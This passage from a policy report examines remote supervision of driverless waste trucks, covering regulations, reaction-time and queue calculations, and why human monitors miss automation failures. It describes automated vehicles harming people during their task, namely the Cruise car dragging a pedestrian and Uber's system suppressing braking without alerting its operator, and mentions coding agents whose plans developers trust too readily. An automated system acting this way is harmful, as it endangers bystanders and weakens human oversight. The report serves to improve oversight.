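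If a manoeuvre that the supervisor specifies would endanger anyone, the truck must not carry it out and must go to its safe state instead. This reverses the usual picture of oversight, in which the person corrects the machine. The rule makes sense here because the truck's sensors may detect a cyclist whom the camera picture doesn't show, and because wrongly rejecting a manoeuvre usually causes only a delay.

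The supervisor must also be able to deactivate the driving function at any time, and must do so immediately when the vehicle signals that it is necessary. Bundestag papers on the final wording define the safe state as a standstill in the safest possible place, which the vehicle may reach by itself or on the supervisor's instruction. If the radio link fails, German law requires the truck to go there automatically, whereas EU type-approval requires manufacturers to analyse the loss of the link.

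One person may supervise several vehicles, because the Act sets no ratio of vehicles to supervisors and requires the vehicle to drive without permanent monitoring. The Act does require a person to respond when the vehicle sends a request. If ten trucks sent requests at once, one person might have to handle them all. The Act leaves this problem to the vehicle's keeper, who must ensure that somebody performs the supervisor's tasks.

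*Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), by the German digital industry association Bitkom, proposes that the law also let a company hold the role. This would suit control rooms that run in shifts, where the person responsible for a truck may change several times a day, but it would be less clear who is supposed to stop a truck. The present rule gives each truck an identifiable person with the power to stop it, and that is worth keeping even if the employer takes on more of the legal liability.

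Bitkom also objects to repeating much of the approval process whenever an operator extends its area to adjacent streets. A waste company that adds one housing estate to a round would have the same complaint, unless the estate has a steep hill or school that changes the risks.

Germany regulates remote driving in a separate ordinance. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2024) was the draft, and the final version took effect in December 2025.

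### Britain's test of self-driving

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle in Great Britain travels "autonomously" only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately in the driving. Ministers can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it is capable of travelling autonomously, safely and legally. A truck that is safe only while a supervisor watches, ready to stop it, therefore cannot be authorised. A waste company may still watch its authorised trucks, but the authorisation cannot depend on this supervision.

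The Act provides for licensed operators of vehicles with nobody in charge on board. A licensed operator can be a company, and has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. Britain thus requires an organisation, whereas Germany requires a natural person. The Act leaves the number of staff, their training and their working conditions to the licensing rules.

The Act sets a safety standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. In the report that preceded the Act, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission considered several standards and recorded the view that all of them were too low. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, so no waste company can rely on it yet.

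The British approach has the better starting point, because it does not rely on a person's quick reactions to make the vehicle safe. The German approach is more useful to a control-room manager today, because it specifies what the person does. The two are compatible, since a truck could pass the British test and still need a supervisor's permission under German law to cross a white line.

### Belgium's trial permits

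Belgium deals with driverless vehicles through permits for individual trials. The highway code lets the transport minister exempt a trial from some traffic rules, and the permit's conditions set out what the person supervising the vehicle must do. Under its permit, the Leuven grocery vehicle needed a remote driver, unlike the Brussels vans.

In Leuven, the company planned to run the vehicle from mid-May to the end of August 2026, at up to 25 km/h, inside the city's ring road but outside the pedestrian zone. Neerman also reports that the company hopes one operator might eventually manage several vehicles. The permit ruled that out, because nobody can steer two vehicles through traffic at once. Under the same condition, a waste company would still need one driver per vehicle, working at a desk instead of in the cab.

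### The supervisory function in machinery law

A small purpose-built collector that cannot exceed 25 km/h would probably fall under machinery law rather than vehicle law. The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and includes rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which travels and works without an operator's permanent involvement. Where relevant, such a machine must have a "supervisory function" that lets a supervisor receive information and alerts remotely and give a few commands.

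The supervisor's commands are narrower than in EU vehicle law. The supervisor may stop the machine, start it, or bring it to a safe position and safe state, but may not use the supervisory function to choose a new route or approve a way round a fallen branch. The information the supervisor receives must give a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and warn of dangers that require intervention. The supervisor need not watch continuously, so alerts must draw their attention back in time to intervene.

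The supervisor's commands must work only when that person can see the machine and its working area, directly or by camera. Read literally, this rule means that a broken camera would disable the remote stop as well as the remote start. Another rule provides a remedy, because the machine must not be able to operate while the supervisory function is inactive. The manufacturer therefore needs to treat a lost camera picture as an inactive function and make the collector stop by itself. An active function doesn't prove that anyone is watching the screen, so a collector could comply with this second rule while its control room was switched on but empty.

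As well as being supervised, a machine whose movement could endanger people must work inside a protected enclosure or have devices that detect people, domestic animals and obstacles. An enclosure could work in a depot, but on a residential street a driverless waste collector would depend on detection.

A bin lift on an ordinary truck is also machinery, but it isn't an autonomous mobile machine, so it falls under the general requirements and not the rules on the supervisory function. The loader must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone before starting the lift, or the controls must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the lift must give a warning before it starts. A remote supervisor watching several streets could hardly do the loader's check for each bin. If the lift's safety depends on software that develops its own behaviour or logic through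 learning, the regulation also requires that it always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe.

The same truck can therefore have a remote operator under vehicle law and a lift operator under machinery law, and neither is certain to notice in time if the ADS starts to drive off while the lift is raised. The waste company should ask the manufacturer what prevents this.

The table applies the test from earlier in the report, which asks whether an action waits for a person, to each set of rules.

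| Rules | Is a person compulsory? | In the loop | On the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU type-approval, Regulation 2022/1426 | Only if the safety concept relies on one | Confirming a manoeuvre proposed at a standstill; restarting, if the design leaves this to a person | Requesting a stop or deactivating the ADS |
| UN Regulation 185, without a fallback user | No one has to be ready to drive | Lifting a remote termination order | Remote termination |
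| Germany | Yes, a natural person | Releasing or specifying an exceptional manoeuvre | Deactivating the driving function |
| Britain, with nobody in charge on board | A licensed operator, which may be a company | Left to the licensing rules and vehicle design | Detecting and responding to problems |
| Belgium, Leuven permit | Yes, a remote driver | All driving | No separate role, because the operator drives |
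| Machinery Regulation, autonomous mobile machines | A supervisory function, where relevant | Remote start | Remote stop, or bringing the machine to a safe position |

### The campaign for an operator on board

The Teamsters union represents drivers and many refuse workers in the United States. It has lobbied several states to require a trained human operator inside any autonomous vehicle that makes commercial deliveries, Thubron reports in *PepsiCo deploys fleet of driverless trucks to deliver Doritos and drinks*. California's governor vetoed bills with a similar aim for heavy vehicles in 2023 and 2024.

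PepsiCo is a good example of what the union opposes. It runs 41 driverless trucks, 35 of them in Arizona, between bottling plants, warehouses and shops. The trucks carried safety drivers from 2022, and fully driverless deliveries began in June 2025. The company responds to safety concerns by saying that the trucks have had no accidents on public roads. It says some drivers could retrain to manage the equipment, coordinate workers at the shops or unload goods, but admits that the trucks could let it grow without hiring as many people.

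The accident record is encouraging but only weak evidence of safety. If each truck drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover about two million miles a year, while the United States has roughly one road death for every 80 million miles driven. A fleet this size could go many years without a death even if it were no safer than ordinary traffic. The routes are also short and repetitive, which suits the software, and PepsiCo's staff do the unloading.

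Unlike a remote operator, an operator on board hears and feels what the truck is doing, does not depend on a video link, and can put out warning triangles or talk to the police in person. But being on board does not make someone attentive, and a person in the cab of a reversing waste truck may have a worse view of the loader than the truck's cameras provide. Where a truck has a loader, a worker is already at the scene. A law that gave the loader a stop control and the authority to use it would probably improve safety more than one that put an operator in the cab, although it would protect fewer jobs.

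No US federal law specifically governs autonomous trucks, and Arizona lets companies certify their own driverless vehicles. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, is updating its guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs lists "Remote Assistance and Operational Oversight" among the proposed chapters. The guidance will be voluntary, and the agency is taking comments until at least July 2027.

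## Whether a remote supervisor can act in time

Most of the laws just described let one person supervise several driverless trucks from a control room. Whether that person can prevent an accident depends on how far a truck travels before a remote command takes effect, and on how long the truck waits for help when others need it too.

### A child steps out

Suppose a child steps out from between parked cars, 8 metres ahead of one of the example fleet's trucks. The truck is doing 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second. Its stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the distance it covers while braking:

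d = vt + v²/2a

Here v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration, which is 5 m/s² in this example.

Even a remote supervisor who is watching this truck and presses stop would act too late, assuming it takes 2 seconds in total for the picture to reach the control room, the supervisor to react and the command to travel back. The truck covers 11 metres in that time and another 3 while braking, about 14 in all. It reaches the child after 1.4 seconds, still at full speed.

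If the truck's own sensors apply the brakes after 0.3 seconds, it needs less than 5 metres and stops with 3 to spare.

The remote supervisor does much better at low speed. At 5 km/h the truck needs about 3 metres to stop, even with the 2-second delay. The stopping distance reaches 8 metres at about 12 km/h. Above that speed, even an attentive supervisor cannot stop the truck in time to save this child.

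Doubling the vehicle's braking deceleration would take only 1.5 metres off its 14-metre stopping distance under a remote supervisor, because it travels most of that distance during the delay before braking.

### How realistic the two seconds are

Part of the delay is technical. Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured it on a remotely driven car in Luxembourg. They timed the steering command with motion sensors on the remote steering wheel and the car's own, and used a light in front of the car's camera to time how long the picture took to reach the operator's screen. The picture took about 200 milliseconds and the steering command about 300, a total of about half a second on both 4G and 5G.

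Only about 25 of those 500 milliseconds came from the mobile network. The camera and the steering mechanism accounted for nearly 400, so a faster network would not help much. The car was stationary in a car park with a good signal, and a truck moving between tall buildings might have a longer delay.

Other measurements are similar or slightly better. In *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026), most video delays were between 150 and 160 milliseconds, not counting network delay. A stop command can also be quicker than steering. In *Trajectory Guidance* (2024), an emergency button started a pre-set stopping manoeuvre after about 70 milliseconds.

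The technology therefore uses up to half a second, which leaves the supervisor about 1.5 seconds to notice the child, decide and press the button. Someone already looking at the right screen could plausibly do that. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of studies of drivers taking over from an automated car, found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Taking the wheel is harder than pressing a button, but those drivers were sitting in the car and usually received a request to take over. The supervisor gets no such request if the ADS has not detected the child.

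A distracted supervisor takes much longer to react. Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers' reaction time* (2024) describes a study of people overseeing a 40-tonne automated truck in north-east England. Those who had been doing a reading task reacted 5.3 seconds later on average when the truck needed them. Adding this delay to the 2 seconds gives 7.3 seconds, which lowers the break-even speed in the example to below 4 km/h, slower than walking.

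A response time of 0.3 seconds is optimistic for the truck's own brakes. In *Brake Response Times of Advanced Emergency Braking Systems*, Taylor (2024) tested ten cars from model years 2019 to 2022 with a pedestrian dummy that walked out from behind a fence. The median time from the dummy's appearance to full braking was 1.17 seconds, and the fastest was 0.76. The car didn't brake at all in 12 of 207 tests, though all 12 involved the same two cars.

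| Who stops the truck | Delay | Distance at 5 km/h | At 12 km/h | At 20 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-board system, as assumed | 0.3 s | 0.6 m | 2.1 m | 4.8 m |
| On-board system, median in Taylor's cars | 1.17 s | 1.8 m | 5.0 m | 9.6 m |
| Remote supervisor watching this truck | 2 s | 3.0 m | 7.8 m | 14.2 m |
| Remote supervisor distracted by reading | 7.3 s | 10.3 m | 25.4 m | 43.6 m |

To stop within 8 metres from 20 km/h, the truck must reach full braking within 0.88 seconds. Only about a tenth of Taylor's tests achieved this. The table's distances are slightly too long for his cars, which lost some speed before braking fully. An ADS that is already tracking everything around it may react faster than a car's safety add-on, but a heavy truck's air brakes take longer to build up pressure. With the median delay, the truck would still hit the child, at no more than about 14 km/h.

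On-board braking therefore doesn't guarantee that a truck will stop in time either. A truck with a 1.17-second delay would have to slow to about 17 km/h to do so, so the best protection is probably a lower speed limit past parked cars. A city should also ask the manufacturer for response times measured with the truck fully loaded.

### Which tasks can wait for a person

A remote supervisor can safely do any task that lets the truck wait in a harmless place until the answer arrives. Examples are approving entry into a yard, choosing a way round a fallen branch and deciding whether a truck may restart after a fault. The supervisor can also act early on hazards that develop slowly, for example by slowing every truck near a school ten minutes before lessons end.

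A remote supervisor cannot respond in time to avoid a collision at 20 km/h or to stop a lifting arm as a child walks under it. The arm may finish its movement within two seconds. Both tasks belong to on-board systems and, for the lift, also to the loader standing next to it.

Companies that run driverless vehicles divide the work in much the same way. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey sent seven American firms questions about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, replied that a truck should stay safe even if nobody answers its request. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, wrote that its remote requests "aren't designed to help the AV with real-time collision avoidance". Tesla lets its staff drive a robotaxi remotely, but only as a last resort and at no more than 10 mph (16 km/h). At that speed the calculation above gives a stopping distance of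 about 11 metres, though someone actively driving should react faster than someone only watching.

Slow manoeuvres fall in between. A truck reversing into a yard at 5 km/h needs about 3 metres to stop if the supervisor is watching, and about 10 if the supervisor has turned to another task. The supervisor therefore has to keep watching the truck until it stops. The ADS should also do the braking once the supervisor presses stop. In *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), 57.9% of participants described braking as a challenge, and some found it hard to judge how quickly the vehicle was slowing.

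A remote supervisor who has plenty of time can still give a wrong answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the firms' replies, cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. All seven firms had assured the senator that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. A supervisor who relies on a poor camera picture to approve a vehicle's entry into a yard could make a similar mistake.

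### How many trucks one person can help

Suppose that each truck sends a request for help every 20 minutes on average and that each request takes the supervisor 2 minutes. One truck would take up a tenth of the supervisor's time, so ten trucks would take up all of it. Queues would form well before that, because requests do not arrive at even intervals.

In the simplest queue model, requests arrive at random at a rate of λ per minute, and one person can deal with μ per minute. The average wait before the supervisor turns to a truck is λ/(μ(μ − λ)). The supervisor here can deal with 0.5 requests a minute. Going from five trucks to eight raises the request rate from 0.25 to 0.4 a minute and the average wait from 2 minutes to 8 minutes. If all eight ask at once, the last one waits 14 minutes while the supervisor deals with the other seven.

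The model is crude, and some of its simplifications make the waits look too long. It assumes that a truck waiting for help keeps sending new requests at the same rate, but a truck stopped at a yard gate sends no more requests. Correcting this greatly reduces the average waits, as the table shows. The model also assumes that the time requests take varies widely. If every request took exactly 2 minutes, the waits in the simple model would halve.

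| Trucks per supervisor | Average wait, simple model | Average wait if waiting trucks send no new requests | Longest wait if all ask at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 min | about 1 min | 8 min |
| 8 | 8 min | about 2 min | 14 min |
| 10 | grows without limit | about 3.5 min | 18 min |

Other simplifications make the waits look too short. The supervisor in the model never takes a break and needs no time to understand a new scene. If each request took 30 seconds longer, the queue for eight trucks would grow without limit in the simple model. The most serious simplification is the assumption that trucks request help independently of one another, which does not hold in a storm or a power cut.

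A supervisor who is answering one truck's request is not watching the others. In the simple model, a supervisor of eight trucks spends 80% of the time answering requests. The fleet's owner might describe the supervisor as being on the loop for all eight, but nobody is watching seven of them during that time.

If two supervisors share 16 trucks, the average wait in the simple model falls from 8 minutes to about 3.6, because a truck no longer waits for one busy person while the other is idle. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) found the same benefit when one team, instead of three, covered three counties. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a comparison of ways to guide automated vehicles past road works, found that it was feasible, within limits, for one person to handle more than one request at a time. Participants were more satisfied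 with two requests than with one, but they were alert and fresh, and a supervisor in the seventh hour of a shift may not be.

Supervisors can also lengthen the queue by intervening when nothing is wrong. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) reports a study in which 24 people monitored simulated fleets of three, five, seven and nine vehicles and were asked to call a second operator if a vehicle got stuck. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely they were to call. More than half of the unnecessary calls were about vehicles that had stopped to pick up or drop off passengers. A waste truck makes routine stops all day, so the supervisor's screen should show why it is standing still.

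### What operators publish about staffing

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the best-known staffing figures. In February 2026 the company had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. The number of cars on the road per agent is lower, because some cars are always charging or parked, and Waymo treats the exact figure as confidential.

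Such a ratio is possible because the agents answer requests from the cars rather than watch them. Waymo says an exchange typically takes seconds. If each exchange took 2 minutes, as in the example fleet, and agents were busy 80% of the time, a car could ask for help only about once every 107 minutes. A city therefore can't use Waymo's ratio as a model for its waste trucks without knowing how often they will ask for help and how long the answers will take.

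Waymo's competitors publish less. According to Markey's office, all seven firms refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. China long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles but has since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress, a website that collects data on technology and living standards. With three trucks per supervisor, the last truck in the example waits 4 minutes if all three need help at once.

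### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car first sends a request for a remote agent to confirm that it can go, and waits for an answer.

According to Waymo's filing to the California regulator (Waymo, 2026), the first traffic lights failed around noon, and for hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above normal and replies slowed, so some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

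Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest of the stopped cars. Waymo points out that some of the stops had ordinary causes such as traffic. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to a Waymo statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology. Although the system mostly worked, the delays in the remaining cases were enough to obstruct a city.

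SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire itself. (It also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's filing shows that this is roughly the number of stops.)

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. The queue model supports this view. Each car behaved cautiously, but the power cut caused hundreds of them to send remote agents the same query within a few hours. Hiring enough agents for such a day would leave most of them idle the rest of the year.

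Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of requests its cars send. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often, and a sudden rise in requests about traffic lights that are out triggers an alert. The waste company would need something similar for the morning after a storm, when branches lie across half of its streets. It could cancel some rounds before the trucks leave the depot, which would take a dispatcher a few minutes and spare the supervisor dozens of requests.

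### When stopping does harm

The cars that delayed the ambulance in San Francisco were in a condition their designers regard as fairly safe. A waste truck could cause a worse delay, because on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, a stationary truck closes the road and an ambulance crew can't push 18 tonnes aside. If the remote supervisor has seven other requests to answer first, the wait could be 14 minutes. The supervisor should therefore answer requests involving blocked emergency vehicles first. The company could also train loaders to move a stopped truck and make sure they hold the right licence.

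In San Francisco in October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors, moved when it should have stayed put. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked too late, ran over her and stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact.

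The Cruise car set off again a twentieth of a second later. Its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car was pulling over to reach its safe state. It dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). It stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact. She survived with severe injuries.

Remote staff connected to the car within 5 seconds, which is fast by all the standards above, but the dragging had already begun. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them before moving. He suspects that public criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have pushed the designers towards clearing the lane quickly.

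His advice is right for a waste truck, which has large blind areas and works among people on foot. After any contact that might involve a person, the truck should stay still until someone has looked underneath, even if it blocks the street. Waiting a few minutes could save a life after a collision, though it achieves little at a dark traffic light. Waymo's letter to Markey instead describes a car that pulls over after a collision, with or without confirmation from a remote agent, and doesn't explain how the car first makes sure nobody is underneath.

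The stop button also has limits when the lifting gear is in use. Pressing it while the arm is raised may leave a full bin hanging over the pavement. Lowering the bin might be safer, unless someone is standing below. If the compactor blade has caught a loader's sleeve, stopping the blade prevents further injury, but the blade has to move back to free the loader.

A truck should have one button that halts everything, because it is simple to use in a panic. The manufacturer also needs to provide separate controls to lower the arm, retract the blade and move the truck a few metres, and to decide who may use each. The loader or another person at the truck should control the arm and the blade, because a supervisor watching by camera may not see where everyone's hands are.

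## Whether people notice when automation fails

A fast video link and a short queue help only if the supervisor notices that something is wrong. Suppose a truck in the example fleet requests approval to reverse into a yard, and its ADS has failed to detect a man crouching beside a skip. One supervisor approves the request and turns to another truck, so nobody is watching when the man comes into view. A second watches throughout and sees him, but has only just switched to this truck and doesn't realise it will swing towards the skip. A third sees a dark shape, notices the ADS has marked the yard as clear, and decides the ADS must be right.

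Psychologists call these loss of vigilance, loss of situation awareness and automation bias. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A loud alarm might regain the attention of the supervisor who turned away, but it would do little for the one who looked straight at the man but trusted the software. Real accidents often involve more than one of these failures, and researchers use "complacency" loosely for both inattention and excessive trust. Article 14 of the AI Act names only automation bias.

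### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known explanation of these failures comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which dealt mainly with chemical plants and similar industries, where computers were taking over from people at control panels. Engineers automate a process partly because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not automate. That usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

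Someone who takes over from automation needs practised skills, which fade without use, and an up-to-date understanding of the process, which takes time to build. Plant operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act at once after hours of doing nothing does not have that understanding.

Bainbridge cites research by the psychologist Norman Mackworth showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Engineers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when it stops working. They can make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

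Finally, Bainbridge argues that the operator monitoring the computer has "an impossible task". The computer has the job because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the engineers brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has little basis for overruling it.

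That step is less convincing for driving than for chemistry. Judging an outcome is often easier than producing it, and a person can see that a truck is about to hit a cyclist without understanding its software. Most people could supervise a truck well for five minutes, but it is hard to do so for a whole shift in which nothing happens.

### Losing attention

Mackworth's best-known experiment came out of wartime concern about radar operators who missed signals. He had people watch a pointer tick round a blank clock face for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour.

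A truck heading for a child is much easier to see than a double tick, so half an hour is not a fixed limit for control rooms. But the supervisor, like Mackworth's subjects, is watching for rare signals, and a good ADS makes them rarer. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, explain that complacency usually sets in with highly reliable automation, because people learn to expect it to work flawlessly.

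Suppose one supervisor watches ten trucks, and once every two years each truck makes a dangerous mistake that the supervisor could correct. The supervisor would have to correct one about every ten weeks, after some 350 hours of watching the trucks work properly. Halving the error rate would double the time between mistakes.

A more reliable truck is still the better one to buy if fewer mistakes get past its supervisors, even when they catch a smaller share of them. If trucks make ten mistakes and supervisors catch half, five get through. If more reliable trucks make only five mistakes and supervisors catch 30%, 3.5 get through on average.

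Newer studies of vehicle supervision partly confirm the older work. In the Newcastle truck experiment, supervisors who had been reading reacted several seconds late. But Bogg and Birrell's volunteers often called for help when nothing was wrong, especially when a vehicle had stood still for a long time.

The two results are compatible if people's attention goes to whatever looks unusual. A stationary vehicle looks unusual, but a truck driving at normal speed towards a person its software has misclassified as cardboard looks normal until the last moment.

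### Losing the picture

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. People can lose it even while they are watching.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied people doing a simulated navigation task. An expert system, a program that recommends decisions, gave participants different levels of help, from none to making every choice itself. When the program failed, participants had to decide alone. Those who had relied on more automation had lower situation awareness, which was associated with slower decisions after the failure.

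Under automation, participants understood less well what the facts on the screen meant for their task. Endsley and Kiris attribute this mostly to the change from working out decisions to passively receiving them. Inattention doesn't explain it, because participants still knew the basic facts.

Kaber and Endsley then looked for an amount of automation that would keep people involved. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen, with the work divided between person and computer in ten ways. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation cut out three times, for a minute each time, and the student had to take over. In the others, the experimenters froze the screen three times and asked the student what was happening and what would happen next.

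Students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped devise the strategy, perhaps because considering its suggestions took extra effort. But students who did everything by hand let the most boxes through, so the experiment does not support going back to manual control.

The experiment suggests giving a fleet supervisor real choices, such as where a truck should wait during a street market. However, ten minutes is too short for the students to get bored, and they presumably noticed at once when control passed to them. It tests how well people take over, but gives little evidence about whether they would notice that they need to.

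Automation can also hide the evidence that something is wrong. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific in which one engine gradually failed, but the pilot did not notice because the autopilot compensated. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft fell thousands of feet, and the crew regained control a few seconds before it would have hit the ocean.

Bainbridge advises that automatic systems should fail obviously. If a sticking brake makes a waste truck correct its steering more and more, the truck should alert the supervisor long before it reaches the limit of what it can correct.

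### Going along with the machine

Airlines and regulators introduced automated decision aids in cockpits largely to reduce human error, as the NASA report *Automation* describes, but such aids can also cause errors. In an experiment that the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, some people did a simulated flight task with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid, and others did it without one.

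People with an automated aid missed events that it didn't flag. They also followed its wrong advice, even when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were always correct. The group without the aid monitored better.

If the software is right about 199 yards out of 200, a supervisor who approves every request without checking is right just as often, with less effort. Trusting the machine is therefore often sensible, and is dangerous only because the mistake in the remaining yard may kill someone.

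Gaube and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues as evidence that overseers can miss errors or fail to intervene effectively. It pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks.

In spotting fake hotel reviews, for example, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are worse at it than the AI overrule it at the wrong moments.

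That is a warning for yard approvals, because the truck's sensors may eventually judge a yard better than a supervisor looking at a camera image. But the meta-analysis uses a demanding benchmark, and its participants did do better with AI than without. Average accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. A supervisor who needlessly delays fifty trucks and prevents one death is less accurate than a truck working alone, but is well worth employing.

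Expertise only partly protects people from missing automation failures. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced software developers overseeing AI coding agents tended to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests. The developers could have taken longer to check, whereas a fleet supervisor may have a queue to get through.

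### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame.

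The vehicle was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own ADS, with an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. Uber's procedures required her to watch the road, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. Shortly before 10 p.m., the car was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h) when Herzberg crossed in front of it, away from any crosswalk.

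| Seconds before impact | The ADS | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle", and predicts no conflict | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
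| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gradually | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator takes the wheel | Steers left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, often a stationary one. It therefore tracked her for about four seconds without predicting that she would walk into the car's path.

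Uber added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard, and Uber relied on the operator to step in meanwhile. But the software didn't alert her when the pause began. When the pause ended, the car still didn't brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if that could prevent a crash, not just soften it.

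Vasquez had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. Her longest glance, on the same stretch of road during the previous lap, lasted 26.5 seconds. According to the NTSB, she had put her phone there to stream a television show. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, enough to prevent the crash.

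Familiarity explains her behaviour better than the half-hour limit on vigilance does. The 26.5-second glance came only about 15 minutes after the car entered public roads, but she had already completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB concluded that her distraction was a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed a three-week training programme and won a performance award, and investigators found no evidence of fatigue.

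Uber had removed two protections that might have made up for the operator's inattention. One was the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming ideal sensors. The braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

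The other protection was a second operator in the passenger seat. Uber dropped this role about five months before the crash, which let it put more test vehicles on the road. It gave the sole operator a tablet for noting unusual events. Other companies, including Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

Uber could also have seen what its operators were doing, because each car had an inward-facing camera. But supervisors seldom watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, in the ten months or so before the crash they caught 18 operators breaking the phone ban, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Finding that many violations in so few checks should have suggested to Uber that the problem was widespread. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos.

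The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It said the contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there, which drugs may have influenced, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

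In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part (WAMC, 2019). The company had already settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019). In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide (Shepardson, Reuters).

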